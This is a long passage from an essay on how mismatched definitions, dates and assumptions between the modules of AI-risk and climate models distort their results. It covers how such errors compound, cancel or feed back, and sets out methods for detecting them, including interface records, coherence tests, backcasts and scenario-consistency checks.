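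Shared scenarios can expose disagreement between models by removing differences in background assumptions that would otherwise obscure it. Riahi and colleagues compared the carbon prices needed to limit forcing to 2.6 W/m² in SSP2. Average prices ranged from about $10 to $110 per ton across the models, although all assumed the same population and economic growth. The differences had to come from the models and from how their builders interpreted the rest of the SSP2 narrative.

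Two experts might both put the risk of AI catastrophe at 30% in a world where countries race and 5% in one where they cooperate. If one gives the race an 80% chance and the other gives it 20%, their overall estimates are 25% and 10%. They disagree only about whether countries will race or cooperate, but without the scenarios they would appear to disagree about how dangerous AI is. Someone who replaced their probabilities with equal weights would report 17.5% for both and hide the disagreement.

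AI risk projects should therefore use shared scenarios, as long as nobody has to agree on how likely they are. A project could start with three or four scenarios that differ in the speed of progress, the number of rivals and the strength of regulation. Every team would run its module for each scenario, and each expert would assign their own probabilities. The project would need to revise the scenarios regularly, since AI forecasts can change substantially within months.

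Experts should also be able to give some probability to a future that matches none of the scenarios. Otherwise the project may get no usable answer from them, as happened with some of Carlsmith's reviewers. If an expert assigns 70% to the shared scenarios, with an average risk of 10%, and 30% to other futures, the scenarios account for 7 percentage points of risk. The expert then has to estimate the risk in the other futures. Scaling the 70% up to 100% would assume that those futures have the same average risk as the scenarios.

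## How several mismatches add up or cancel

A model with many modules can contain several mismatches, and their errors can reinforce or offset one another. Three of the earlier examples show how far a single mismatch can move the result:

- Mismatched definitions gave a risk of 12% instead of 7.5%, a ratio of 1.6.
- Using the mean arrival date gave 14.1% instead of 22.5%, a ratio of 0.63.
- Losing a common cause gave 12.5% instead of 17%, a ratio of 0.74.

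Suppose one model can contain any of the three, the ratios multiply, and the correct risk is 10%.

| Mismatches in the model | Ratio | Computed risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| Definition | 1.60 | 16.0% |
| Mean date | 0.63 | 6.3% |
| Common cause | 0.74 | 7.4% |
| Definition and mean date | 1.00 | 10.0% |
| Definition and common cause | 1.18 | 11.8% |
| Mean date and common cause | 0.46 | 4.6% |
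| All three | 0.74 | 7.4% |

The first two mismatches, in the definition and the date, cancel almost exactly. If a model contains only those two, a team that corrects the definition but overlooks the date moves the total from 10% to 6.3%. In a model with all three, correcting only the definition moves the total from 7.4% to 4.6%, further from the correct figure. Correcting only the common cause gives 10%, so the team might stop there with two mismatches still in the model.

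Modellers can't count on mismatches cancelling out. Suppose a model has four mismatches, each equally likely to multiply or divide the risk by 1.5, independently of the others. In 6 of the 16 possible combinations the errors cancel exactly, in 8 the result is wrong by a factor of 2.25, and in 2 it is wrong by a factor of about 5.

### When the ratios do not multiply

The ratios can be multiplied together only if each mismatch changes the result by the same percentage whether or not the others are present. This condition fails if the mismatches affect separate routes to catastrophe. Suppose 6 percentage points of the 10% risk come from loss of control and 4 from misuse. If one mismatch multiplies the first part by 1.6 and another multiplies the second by 0.63, the total is 9.6% + 2.5% = 12.1%, instead of the 10% in the table.

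Mismatches can also interact. Suppose AI that can do desk work is equally likely to arrive in 2030 or 2060, but only AI that can do every job can cause a catastrophe. By 2070, this stronger AI exists in 80% of the futures with the early arrival and 20% of those with the late one. If it exists, the risk is 40% in the early case and 5% in the late case. The correct risk is

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.165

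Treating all desk-work AI as the stronger kind gives 22.5%, which is 1.36 times the result without either mismatch. Using the mean date, with an average chance of 50% that the stronger AI exists, gives 7.1%, or 0.43 times that result. Multiplying the result without mismatches by both ratios predicts 9.6% for a model with both mismatches, but the model would compute 14.1%.

The average of 50% doesn't reflect that the stronger AI is most likely to exist in the more dangerous early futures. A model that treats all desk-work AI as the stronger kind doesn't use that average, so it avoids part of the error. The modeller has to run the model with both mismatches to find their combined effect.

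### Why routine checks miss the errors

Modellers often represent uncertainty by random sampling. A program draws a value for each input from a range, calculates the result and repeats this thousands of times. In the definition example, the forecasters might give desk-work AI a probability between 50% and 70%, and the catastrophe specialists might put the risk from the stronger AI between 15% and 25%. If all values within these ranges are equally likely, the results average 12%, the same wrong answer as before. The correct answer, 7.5%, is the lowest result the program could produce. More sampling doesn't correct the error, because it only brings the average closer to 12%, typically within about 0.2 percentage points with 100 draws and 0.02 with 10,000.

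Sensitivity analysis, which changes a model's inputs to see how much the result moves, is similarly limited because it can test only the assumptions that the model includes as inputs. In the definition example, the mismatched model has no input for the probability that desk-work AI leads to the stronger AI, so nobody can vary it. METR's Thomas Kwa could show how strongly the AI Futures Model depends on the difficulty of successive time-horizon doublings because that was one of its parameters. Varying the parameters of the 2025 timeline model would not have revealed that it counted some of AI's help to researchers twice.

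A plausible total can also reassure reviewers. The model with all three mismatches gives 7.4%, which is between Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% and the later one of more than 10%, so it would not look suspicious. If the team corrected the definition and got 4.6%, reviewers might think the correction was wrong.

Climate models show how offsetting errors can survive a comparison with observations. A model's warming depends roughly on its forcing multiplied by its sensitivity, the warming per unit of forcing. *Twentieth century climate model response and climate sensitivity* found that total human-caused forcing differed by a factor of two across a wide range of models, and that models with more forcing tended to have lower sensitivity. Suppose one model has a forcing of 1 W/m² and warms by 0.8°C per unit, while another has 2 W/m² and warms by 0.4°C per unit. Both reproduce a past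 warming of 0.8°C, but for a future forcing of 4 W/m² the first predicts 3.2°C and the second 1.6°C. Interface mismatches can offset each other in the same way, although the differences in this example are in parameters.

Joining modules can hide their errors. PNNL's *Coupled Models Improve East Asian Monsoon Precipitation Simulation via Bias Compensation* (2020) reports that atmosphere models generally simulate monsoon rain in East Asia poorly on their own. Models that join the atmosphere to the ocean do better, but only because errors offset one another while the atmosphere models' original faults remain.

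Even a realistic value at the interface between modules is weak evidence that the joined model is accurate. *Modification of surface fluxes from component models in global coupled models* examines a joined model in which a good simulation of the heat passing through the sea surface did not always produce an accurate sea temperature.

### Measured errors in climate models

Climate researchers can measure the effect of an inconsistency by running the same models with and without it. *From land use to land cover* (Di Vittorio, Chini and colleagues, 2014) did this for a chain of three models. The scenario from the economic model GCAM included large new forests to help limit forcing to 4.5 W/m². A land-use model, GLM, turned GCAM's regional figures into maps, and a translation program converted the maps into vegetation for the climate model CESM. The modules passed on areas of cropland and pasture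 but not of forest, which each model defined differently. In the standard simulations, CESM's forests gained only 22% of the 11 million km² added in GCAM's scenario from 2005 to 2100.

The researchers first repaired the connection between GCAM and GLM by passing GCAM's forest areas to GLM and halving the vegetation density that GLM required for forest. GLM then reproduced 84% of the planned growth between 2015 and 2040, up from 20%, but it greatly overestimated the total forest area. CESM still reproduced only 17% of the growth, because the translation program did not use the forest areas.

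Di Vittorio and colleagues then changed the translation program so that trees replaced abandoned farmland, which raised CESM's share to 66%. By 2040, plants in this run had gained 19 billion tonnes more carbon than in a run with the old program, and atmospheric carbon dioxide had risen by 8 parts per million less. The comparison used only one run of each version, and the change restored only part of the lost forest. They roughly estimate that restoring all of it could lower carbon dioxide in 2100 by 36 parts per million, and forcing by about 0.33 W/m².

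In one climate model, forest area grew by 35%, compared with 24% in GCAM. But the climate model added only 77% as much forest as GCAM, because it started with about 24 million km² and GCAM started with 41 million. Comparing only the percentages would wrongly suggest that the climate model added more.

Different definitions can also distort the targets that governments use. Scientific models count the carbon that land absorbs or releases as a direct result of human activity, such as planting or felling trees. Countries' official inventories use a broader definition of managed land and include most of the natural carbon uptake on it. Gidden, Gasser and colleagues, in *Aligning climate scenarios to emissions inventories shifts global benchmarks*, calculated that the inventory method gave emissions that were on average 4.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year lower between 2000 and 2020.

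They then recalculated 914 scenarios under both definitions. Under the inventory definition, the world has to reach net-zero carbon dioxide emissions one to five years earlier in scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C. Total emissions before net zero also have to be 15–18% lower in both the 1.5°C and the 2°C scenarios. The warming in each scenario is the same under either definition.

In the 1.5°C scenarios, the difference between the two definitions falls almost to zero in the 2050s or 2060s, as natural uptake weakens, so subtracting a constant 4.4 billion tonnes would not align them. An earlier study had used a constant correction to compare countries' pledges with the scenarios. Gidden and colleagues found that the gap between the pledges and the 2°C scenarios was about 18% larger than in that study, while the gap for the 1.5°C scenarios was about 4% smaller.

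Climate modellers have worked on such problems for decades, but *Toward Artificial Intelligence Enabled Earth System Coupling* (2026) still lists physical consistency across interfaces as a central challenge.

### Feedback loops

When two modules define a number differently, the error enters the next module once in a one-way chain but can enter again on every pass through a loop. Suppose an AI module converts each year's spending on AI into revenue, and an economic module reinvests all the revenue the following year. Each dollar spent earns $1.30 after sales tax. The AI module reports revenue including a 10% sales tax, but the economic module treats the whole amount as money that companies can invest. Spending therefore grows by 43% a year instead of 30%.

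| Years from the start | Correct spending | Computed spending | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $130 billion | $143 billion | 10% |
| 5 | $371 billion | $598 billion | 61% |
| 10 | $1,379 billion | $3,576 billion | 159% |

If advanced AI arrives once annual spending reaches $1 trillion, the model predicts its arrival in year 7 instead of year 9. A catastrophe module that uses this date is off by two years, even though the tax changed each exchange by only 10%.

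Other loops settle down. Suppose a mismatch adds an excess of 10 units, and each pass around the loop returns a fraction g of the excess from the previous pass. If g lies between −1 and 1, the total excess is

10 / (1 − g)

With g = 0.5, the excess grows to 20 units, and with g = 0.9 it grows to 100. If g is 1 or more, it grows without limit. A negative g reduces the error. This could happen if higher spending makes chips more expensive and so reduces later purchases. With g = −0.5, the excess falls to 6.7 units. Mechoso, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Local and Global Views of Systematic Errors of Atmosphere-Ocean General Circulation Models*, warn that feedbacks between parts of the climate can amplify errors in how models represent physical processes.

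Leaving out a feedback between modules also makes their assumptions inconsistent. In *Biospheric feedback effects in a synchronously coupled model*, Thornton, Calvin and colleagues compared one-way and two-way coupling of GCAM and CESM over 90 simulated years. In the two-way version, CESM sent changes in plant growth back to GCAM every five years. Higher yields then made the rise in crop prices 12–25% smaller and reduced the area of cropland by 10%. GCAM's projected fossil fuel emissions were 17% lower by the end of the century. The researchers did not pass these lower emissions back to CESM, so the two-way version still left out part of the feedback.

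Two-way coupling also requires the modules to exchange the right information at the right time. *Bidirectional coupling of a long-term integrated assessment model REMIND v3.0.0* (2022) describes joining a long-term energy model to an hourly model of the power sector. The two models could reach a common solution for the whole system only if they fully exchanged prices, which earlier projects had never fed back to the long-term model.

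In climate models, the ocean and atmosphere modules usually each use the other's average values from an earlier period. Marti, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *A Schwarz iterative method to evaluate ocean–atmosphere coupling schemes*, measured the resulting error by repeating each period until the two modules agreed. Soon after sunrise and before sunset, when sunlight changes fastest, the difference from the standard method was often larger than the quantity being calculated. Running each period twice removed most of the difference but doubled the computation required. Their test used a low-resolution model and did not cover areas with sea ice.

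### If AI risk estimates are very uncertain anyway

When one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 15% and another at 80%, an error from 7.5% to 12% may seem too small to matter. Whether it does depends on the difference between spread and bias. Spread is how much estimates vary around their average, and bias is how far that average is from the truth. Their combined effect is

typical error = √(spread² + bias²)

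With a spread of 15 percentage points, a bias of 4.5 points raises the typical error from 15 to only 15.7 points, so the objection is largely correct for a single estimate.

Averaging estimates reduces their spread but not a bias they all share. If 25 experts make independent errors but all use the same mismatched model, their average has a spread of only 3 points but a typical error of 5.4 points, most of it from the mismatch. In practice, experts' errors are not fully independent, so the spread shrinks more slowly as more experts are added.

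The objection is weaker still for comparisons between policies. Reichert and Borsuk (2005), in *Does high forecast uncertainty preclude effective decision support?*, showed that the difference between two policies can be much less uncertain than the predicted outcome of either. The reason is that many of the unknowns affect both predictions in the same way:

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

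Suppose the predicted risk under each policy has a standard deviation of 15 points, and the two predictions have a correlation of 0.99. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of only 2.1 points, so an error of 3 points in that difference is large.

### Effects on policy rankings

A mismatch leaves the ranking of two policies unchanged if it multiplies the risk under both by the same factor. The next table compares three invented policies using the definition example, where the correct risk is 7.5% and the mismatched model gives 12%.

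| Policy | Correct risk | Mismatched model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.5% | 12% |
| Audits that reduce the risk by 40% in every future | 4.5% | 7.2% |
| Chip limits that make desk-work AI a fifth less likely | 6.0% | 9.6% |
| Robot limits that halve the chance of desk-work AI leading to AI that can do every job | 5.25% | 12% |

The mismatch multiplies both results by 1.6, so audits rank above chip limits in both columns. But it exaggerates the benefit of audits from 3 percentage points to 4.8. A government that would accept their cost only for a reduction of at least 4 points would wrongly adopt audits, even though the ranking is correct.

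The robot limits affect only the step that the mismatch removed. Of the 60 futures in 100 that contain desk-work AI, the limits reduce the number that also contain the stronger AI from 30 to 15. The risk is 20% in those 15 futures and still 5% in the other 45, so the total is 3% + 2.25%, or 5.25%. The mismatched model assumes desk-work AI can already do every job, so the limits have no effect in it. It therefore estimates that they reduce risk by 2.4 points less than the chip limits, when they actually reduce it by 0.75 points more. This 3.15-point error in the comparison is larger than the 2.1-point standard deviation in the previous example.

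Jones, Collins and colleagues, in *Greenhouse Gas Policy Influences Climate via Direct Effects of Land-Use Change*, compared two policies that appeared equal only because the GCAM model left out changes in how much sunlight the land reflects. One policy taxed all carbon emissions, and the other exempted emissions from clearing forests. GCAM projected that both would limit forcing to 4.5 W/m² by 2100, but it counted only the forcing from gases and particles in the atmosphere. Under the second policy, crops replaced about half of the world's forest and reflected more sunlight than the trees had.

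Both CESM runs used the same atmospheric concentrations, so only the land differed. With the second tax, forcing was 1 W/m² lower and the planet warmed by 0.7°C over the century instead of 1.2°C. The two taxes therefore had different effects on temperature, though this doesn't make clearing forests a good policy.

Gidden and colleagues found that, under the inventory definition, land removes about twice as much carbon by mid-century in scenarios based on current policies as in the 1.5°C and 2°C scenarios, mainly because higher carbon dioxide levels make plants grow faster. Using this figure to measure countries' efforts would therefore rank the weakest climate policies first.

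When mismatches cancel, a model can give the right total risk but still misestimate the effect of a policy. In the earlier example, where AI arrives in 2030 or 2060 and the risk halves every ten years, using the mean date gives a risk of 14.1% instead of the correct 22.5%. A second mismatch that multiplies the risk by 1.6 would raise this to 22.6%. If a treaty delays the early arrival to 2040 while safety research continues, the correct risk falls to 12.5%. In the model, the mean date moves from 2045 to 2050 and the risk falls to 16%. The model therefore gives a reduction of 6.6 percentage points instead of 10.

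## How mismatches can be detected

Modellers can look for mismatches between modules by comparing written definitions, checking for numbers that contradict each other, or running the joined model on cases where they already know the answer. No single test finds every kind of mismatch. Random sampling and sensitivity analysis can't replace these tests, because they vary a model's inputs without checking what the inputs mean.

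### Interface records

An interface record describes one interface variable in six fields: definition, unit, baseline, date of the estimate, end year and conditioning clauses. The team that supplies the variable fills in one copy, and the team that receives it fills in another without seeing the first. The receivers write down what the variable must mean for their equations to work. If they saw the suppliers' copy first, they might accept it without checking those equations.

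Suppose forecasters pass a 45% chance of "transformative AI by 2040" to catastrophe specialists. The two records might look like this:

| Field | Forecasters | Catastrophe specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI that could do half of all paid work | AI that is doing half of all paid work |
| Unit | Probability from 0 to 1 | Probability from 0 to 1 |
| Baseline | Paid work as it was in 2026 | Paid work in the year AI arrives |
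| Date of estimate | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| End year | Up to the end of 2040 | Up to the end of 2039 |
| Conditioning clauses | No major war, no ban on large training runs | None |

Only the unit matches. The end year is easy to correct. If the forecasters see a 3% chance that AI arrives during 2040, the specialists should use 42%. Correcting for the missing clauses takes more work, because someone has to forecast arrival in a world with a war or a ban. Reconciling the definitions requires an estimate of how often employers will have adopted the AI by the deadline.

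The comparison finds only the differences that people write down. A team may not think to mention that it expects chips to keep getting cheaper. Two teams may both write "half of all paid work" when one is counting jobs and the other wages. Test cases can expose some of these hidden differences. The teams separately decide whether imaginary systems would count as transformative, such as one that does all office work at three times the cost of a person. If their answers differ, their definitions differ too, even if the wording is identical.

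Modelers also need to record how each module defines "catastrophe." *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of widespread harm, such as several million deaths, and an existential risk as one that threatens humanity's long-term potential. A policy module that requires the probability of a catastrophe would underestimate the danger if it were given the probability of an existential catastrophe.

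AI risk assessment already has some rules for recording assumptions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from industries such as nuclear power and aerospace. Its framework has assessors document the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind their estimates, because one false assumption can make a whole safety assessment fail. This documentation would give a supplier much of what an interface record needs, but it explains how the assessors reached a number, and another team could still misread that number.

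The framework also has assessors place likelihood in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when data is scarce. This is sensible, but it affects which mismatches people notice. If a band runs from 1% to 10%, a mismatch that raises the estimate from 2% to 6% doesn't change the band, while one that raises it from 7.5% to 12% does.

### Checking whether the numbers fit together

A coherence test asks whether any joint distribution could produce all the modules' numbers. Suppose a timeline module gives advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040. A policy module gives it a 20% chance if governments regulate AI strictly and a 40% chance if they don't. If r is the probability of strict regulation, the overall chance of arrival is

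P(A) = 0.2 × r + 0.4 × (1 − r)

The implied probability is 40% if regulation is impossible (r = 0), 20% if it is certain (r = 1), and in between otherwise. No value of r gives 50%, so no joint distribution fits the three numbers.

*Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (2019) relates this kind of test to Bruno de Finetti's definition of coherence in terms of betting odds. Suppose someone treats all three numbers as fair prices. They pay 50 cents for a ticket that is worth $1 if AI arrives. They also sell two such tickets, one for 20 cents, refunded if there is no regulation, and one for 40 cents, refunded if there is. They lose money whether or not there is regulation. With regulation, the ticket they bought cancels the first one they sold, and they lose 30 cents. Without regulation, it cancels the second, and they lose 10 cents.

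With more events, modellers can leave the search to a computer. The unknowns are the probabilities of all the combinations, which in this case are AI with regulation (x₁), AI without it (x₂), regulation without AI (x₃) and neither (x₄). The modules' numbers become equations:

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 1

x₁ + x₂ = 0.5

x₁ = 0.2 × (x₁ + x₃)

x₂ = 0.4 × (x₂ + x₄)

None of the unknowns can be negative. Linear programming is a standard way to solve such systems or show that they have no solution. The general form, which Nils Nilsson published in 1986, works for any number of events. *Coherence of probabilistic constraints on Nash equilibria* (2022) uses a version that also accepts inequalities, so an expert can say "at least 30%" instead of an exact figure.

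The number of unknowns doubles with every event, so ten events have 1,024 combinations and 30 have more than a billion. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every large case, although software for it exists. The size of the problem is unlikely to cause difficulty for a model with three modules and a few interface variables.

Linear programming can also find the highest and lowest values that fit. Suppose the forecasters lower their estimate from 50% to 35%. The numbers now fit, but only if the chance of strict regulation is exactly 25%. If another module uses 70%, the chance of arrival would have to be 26%, which contradicts the forecasters' 35%.

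A consistency test can miss contradictions between estimates that depend on a condition with zero probability. If the forecasters say 40%, the numbers fit only if regulation has zero probability. The equation for regulation then becomes 0 = 0 whatever estimate it contains, so even a 70% chance that AI arrives under regulation and a 70% chance that it doesn't would pass together. *Probabilistic entailment in the setting of coherence* (2013) gives a procedure for catching such contradictions. It finds the conditions that have zero probability in every solution, then repeats the test on the estimates that depend on them. Modellers should still treat such a zero as a warning, since a policy team that supplied an estimate for regulation presumably thought regulation was possible.

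At least one published AI risk model fails the coherence test. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025) presents AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to turn written arguments into probability models. The thesis's design chapter, *AMTAIR*, includes an excerpt from the system's model of Carlsmith's argument. The excerpt gives a 20.8% chance that humanity loses power to AI, and a 95% chance that this would be an existential catastrophe. The catastrophe can't happen without the loss of power, so its probability should be 0.208 × 0.95, or about 19.8%, but the excerpt gives 5%.

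The mismatch probably comes from a number in the wrong place. Multiplying the probabilities of Carlsmith's first three premises (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.4) gives exactly 20.8%, but humanity loses power only if the next two premises are also true, which lowers the probability to 5.4%. Multiplying that by the last premise's 95% gives Carlsmith's overall estimate of about 5%.

AMTAIR's excerpt failed because it stated the same probability in two ways. A simple chain states each probability only once, and any values between 0 and 1 for P(A), P(B | A) and P(C | A and B) fit some joint distribution. A chain therefore always passes the test, even if its builders misunderstood one another. In the earlier definition example, the modules' numbers were a 60% chance of "AGI" and a 20% risk given "AGI". These numbers are coherent if "AGI" is one event, and the test can't detect that the term refers to two different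 events.

Modellers can make the test more useful by collecting estimates that the chain doesn't need. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one reader guessed that asking cybersecurity experts directly about the final outcome would give better estimates than modelling the steps. Even if that is wrong, a direct estimate provides a check on the chain. If the chain gives 12% and the same experts put the overall risk at 4%, modellers need to explain the difference. They can also enter logical facts, such as that AI can't do every job without being able to do desk work.

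A failed test doesn't prove a mismatch, either. The forecasters who said 50% may understand the policy team's question correctly but expect faster progress.

### Running the joined model on known cases

In a backcast, the modeller moves a model's starting date back to, for example, 2022, enters the values recorded for that year and compares the results for the following years with what happened. This is how titotal found the impossible research speed in the AI 2027 model. Comparing the interface variables as well as the final output can reveal errors that cancel each other out in the final output. A good fit is weak evidence if the model's builders used the same years to choose their parameters.

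Backcasts are of little use for a catastrophe module because there are no past AI catastrophes for it to reproduce. They can also miss a mismatch that grows as AI improves, such as the AI Futures Model's double counting of AI's help to researchers.

Testing a model on inputs with known answers doesn't require historical data. For example, the risk from AI should be zero if AI never arrives, and should equal the probability of arrival if catastrophe is certain to follow. The most informative tests separate two things that the modules might confuse. In the definition example, a tester could assume that AI that can do desk work certainly arrives but AI that can do every job never does. The risk should then be 5%, but the mismatched model gives 20%.

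Meyer tested AMTAIR on a textbook example. Rain and a sprinkler both make grass wet, and people seldom run the sprinkler when it rains. AMTAIR produced the correct model, which has three variables and three links. However, this famous example was probably in the language models' training data, so the result is weak evidence of how they handle an unfamiliar argument.

Tracing shows whether the joined model uses each output. The tester changes one output by an absurd amount, such as moving a date by 100 years, and checks whether the final result changes. If it doesn't, either no later module uses that output or something cancels its effect. Tracing would have exposed the unused RE-Bench curve in the AI 2027 model and the forest areas that GCAM never passed on. If the result changes twice as much as expected, two modules may be counting the same thing. But tracing won't catch a mismatch where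 a later module uses an output with the wrong meaning.

In a swap test, modellers replace one module with another that supposedly does the same job. Suppose two timeline modules both forecast "AGI" and two catastrophe modules both give the risk from "AGI". One of each means AI that can do desk work, and the others mean AI that can do every job. With the earlier figures, the four combinations give these risks:

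| Timeline module | Catastrophe module: desk work (12.5%) | Catastrophe module: every job (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Desk work (60%) | 7.5% | 12% |
| Every job (30%) | 3.75% | 6% |

The matching pairs give 7.5% and 6%. The difference is the 1.5% risk from AI that can do desk work but not every job. The mismatched pairs give 12% and 3.75%, so the result depends heavily on which modules the modeller joins. But the table would look the same if all four teams used one definition and disagreed about the facts. Swapping modules can show which interface to examine, but modellers need the written records to learn why the results differ.

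Meyer proposes a larger version, in which modellers test the same policy in several experts' complete models. If the policy lowers the risk in one model and raises it in another, its effect depends on an assumption that the experts don't share.

### Checking the assumed worlds

Scenario checks ask whether the world states that the modules assume could exist together. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes a method that needs only simple addition:

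1. The modellers list the facts that can vary, which the method calls descriptors, and the possible states of each.
2. Experts score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every state of the other descriptors, usually from −3 to +3.
3. For a given scenario, the modellers add up the scores that each state receives from the rest of the scenario.
4. The scenario is consistent if every descriptor is in its highest-scoring state, or tied for highest.

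This example has three descriptors with two states each and uses these invented scores. The opposite states (a mild race, light regulation and slow progress) have the same scores with the sign reversed.

| If this is true | Effect on "intense race" | Effect on "strict regulation" | Effect on "fast progress" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense race | | −2 | +2 |
| Mild race | | +1 | −1 |
| Strict regulation | −1 | | −2 |
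| Light regulation | +1 | | +1 |
| Fast progress | +2 | +1 | |
| Slow progress | −1 | 0 | |

Suppose a timeline module assumes an intense race and fast progress, while a policy module assumes strict regulation. The intense race receives −1 + 2 = +1, so it is consistent with the other two assumptions. Fast progress receives +2 − 2 = 0, which ties with slow progress. Strict regulation receives −2 + 1 = −1, so light regulation fits better and the scenario is inconsistent. Only two of the eight combinations are consistent: an intense race with light regulation and fast progress, and a mild race with strict regulation and slow progress. In Weimer-Jehle's example of five people who influence one another's opinions, 2 of 243 combinations are consistent.

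Adding up the scores can reveal a contradiction that no single pair of assumptions would show. But the result depends on the accuracy of the scores. If the experts rated the effect of a race on strict regulation at −1 instead of −2, the failed scenario would pass.

Scoring is also laborious. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, Ross and Ross (2026) studied Germany's energy transition using 15 descriptors with three states each, which requires 1,890 scores. They had one language model play a panel of five experts, argue about the scores and attach a confidence level to each. Anyone can look up the reasoning behind a score in the transcripts, which exceed 250,000 words. But a single model played all five experts, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

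Ross and Ross warn that a scenario can pass the test without being fully coherent. They add that the method doesn't explicitly represent abrupt breaks in how a system works, a serious limitation for AI risk, where such a break may be the main concern.

Cross-consistency assessment is simpler. The modellers check every pair of conditions and discard any scenario containing a pair that can't occur together. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied this method to AI, using 14 dimensions, such as takeoff speed and race dynamics, with three or four conditions each. The conditions form 15,116,544 combinations but only 981 pairs, so people can check every pair.

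Kilian and colleagues mainly wanted to build scenarios. They surveyed experts on the likelihood and impact of each condition, removed inconsistent pairs, and grouped the remaining pairs into clusters. Their example of a removed pair is a parameter matched with itself, which is a much weaker check than comparing two modules' assumptions about the world. They also acknowledge that some of their dimensions depend on others.

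*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios that came from a similar process. The Centre for Future Generations, which produced them, explains that the team started with nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 combinations, and lists four exclusions that reduce these to 210. Some of these exclusions are based on relevance rather than consistency. One removes every future in which AI research isn't automated and no reliable method exists for aligning very capable AI. Both conditions held when the team was writing. The exclusion may be a reasonable way to shorten a list for policymakers, but a modeller who used the list to check whether two modules' assumptions are consistent would reject a possible world.

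Another exclusion shows how much the check depends on definitions. Unless there is an international agreement, the team rules out combining a clear front-runner, at least a year ahead of its competitors, with a narrow American lead over China. The table of parameters defines a narrow lead as less than a year, which conflicts with an American front-runner. However, the note on the exclusion describes a narrow lead as at least a year, and under that definition the two are compatible.

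Language models can help with this method too. For *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024), a study of possible long-term futures, a language model wrote arguments for and against the consistency of each pair. The researchers then reviewed the arguments and made the decisions themselves, eliminating 8 of 20 pairs.

Builders of AI modules could save effort by naming a published scenario that they assume. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British Government Office for Science, is meant to be a shared baseline across departments. Two modules that name the same scenario can still differ on anything the scenario leaves out.

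### Measuring how much a mismatch matters

Some mismatches are too small to need repair, and how much a mismatch matters depends on what the user wants to know. Mackay (1999), in *Semantic Integration of Environmental Models for Application to Global Information Systems*, proposes a measure of semantic proximity, which scores how closely two modules agree for a particular question.

Mackay demonstrates it on RHESSysD, a regional model of water and vegetation. One module calculates the flow of water over large areas, while another simulates plants in much smaller patches, so they imply different depths for the water table. The program measures the mismatch in three steps:

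1. Rules based on physical facts, such as water flowing downhill, give the size of the disagreement in each patch.
2. The program runs two versions in parallel, one with the original water table and one with a corrected water table.
3. It compares the variable that the user cares about, such as soil moisture, and converts the difference into a score from 0 to 1 for each place on a map.

A user may find that the modules agree well enough in one valley but not in the next. The same idea would apply to policy comparisons. In the earlier example with three policies, the mismatched modules agree closely enough to rank audits against chip limits, but not to judge robot limits.

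The method measures the effect of a mismatch that someone already suspects and knows how to correct. Mackay also thought it needed much more work before it could be applied to other models. AI risk has few rules as firm as the rule that water flows downhill, apart from logical ones, such as the rule that a strict milestone can't be reached before an easier one.

An ontology reasoner can apply logical rules automatically. Suppose the forecasters' ontology specifies that their AGI has no control of robots, the catastrophe specialists' ontology specifies that theirs does, and the joined model equates the two. The reasoner will report a contradiction. But standard reasoners treat a missing statement as unknown rather than false, so if the forecasters never mention robots, the reasoner won't report a contradiction.

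### Extracting assumptions with language models

Filling in records and ontologies by hand takes time, and the builders of an older module may no longer be available, so a language model could read their reports instead. AMTAIR wasn't built to detect mismatches, but its motive is closely related. According to Meyer's *Preface*, groups that worry about AI risk struggle to communicate because their terms and unstated assumptions are incompatible.

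AMTAIR works in two stages. A language model first identifies the claims in a text and which claims influence others. It then answers questions about the probabilities of those claims, with more than 100 questions for Carlsmith's report. Separating the stages lets people correct the structure before the system adds numbers.

Two people with experience in formal logic also did the task by hand, which shows how much of the difficulty comes from the texts themselves. *Appendix M* reports that they agreed on roughly 85% of the main causal links, but that their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6. In a paper on the existential risks of near-term AI, their estimates differed by 20 to 30 percentage points, according to *Appendix N*. They also had to decide how to handle passages that mixed present and future effects, and how many of the paper's background assumptions to write down. An interface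 record includes much the same information under "date" and "conditioning clauses".

*Appendix M* gives AMTAIR an F1 score of 0.75 to 0.80 for structure on well-argued texts. F1 combines the share of correct items that the system finds with the share of its items that are correct. AMTAIR performed about 20% worse on informal blog posts. In 70% of cases, its probabilities were within 15 percentage points of the experts' estimates. These figures are rough at best, because the thesis's design chapter describes comprehensive validation as future work and gives only what it would probably find. Language models have also improved a great deal since 2025.

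AMTAIR's error of 15 points is too large for checking numbers, since it could report a 20% risk as anything from 5% to 35%. It could still help by showing that one report discusses regulation and another never mentions it. But its failures cluster around arguments that rely on unstated background knowledge, where mismatches are most likely to be hard to see. *Discussion*, a later chapter, argues that failures are informative because they expose ambiguities that human readers gloss over, but this only helps if someone looks at the failures.

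Two of AMTAIR's features would need changing before anyone used it to find mismatches. When a text gives no probability, it fills in the least committal value, whereas an interface record should leave the field blank so that someone asks about it. AMTAIR's evaluation also compares descriptions to recognise when differently named claims mean the same thing, but finding a mismatch requires recognising when two modules use the same name for different things.

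### How common mismatches are

No published study appears to have measured how common interface mismatches are in AI risk models. The AI 2027 timeline model contained several, but critics examined it unusually closely, so it isn't a good guide to other models.

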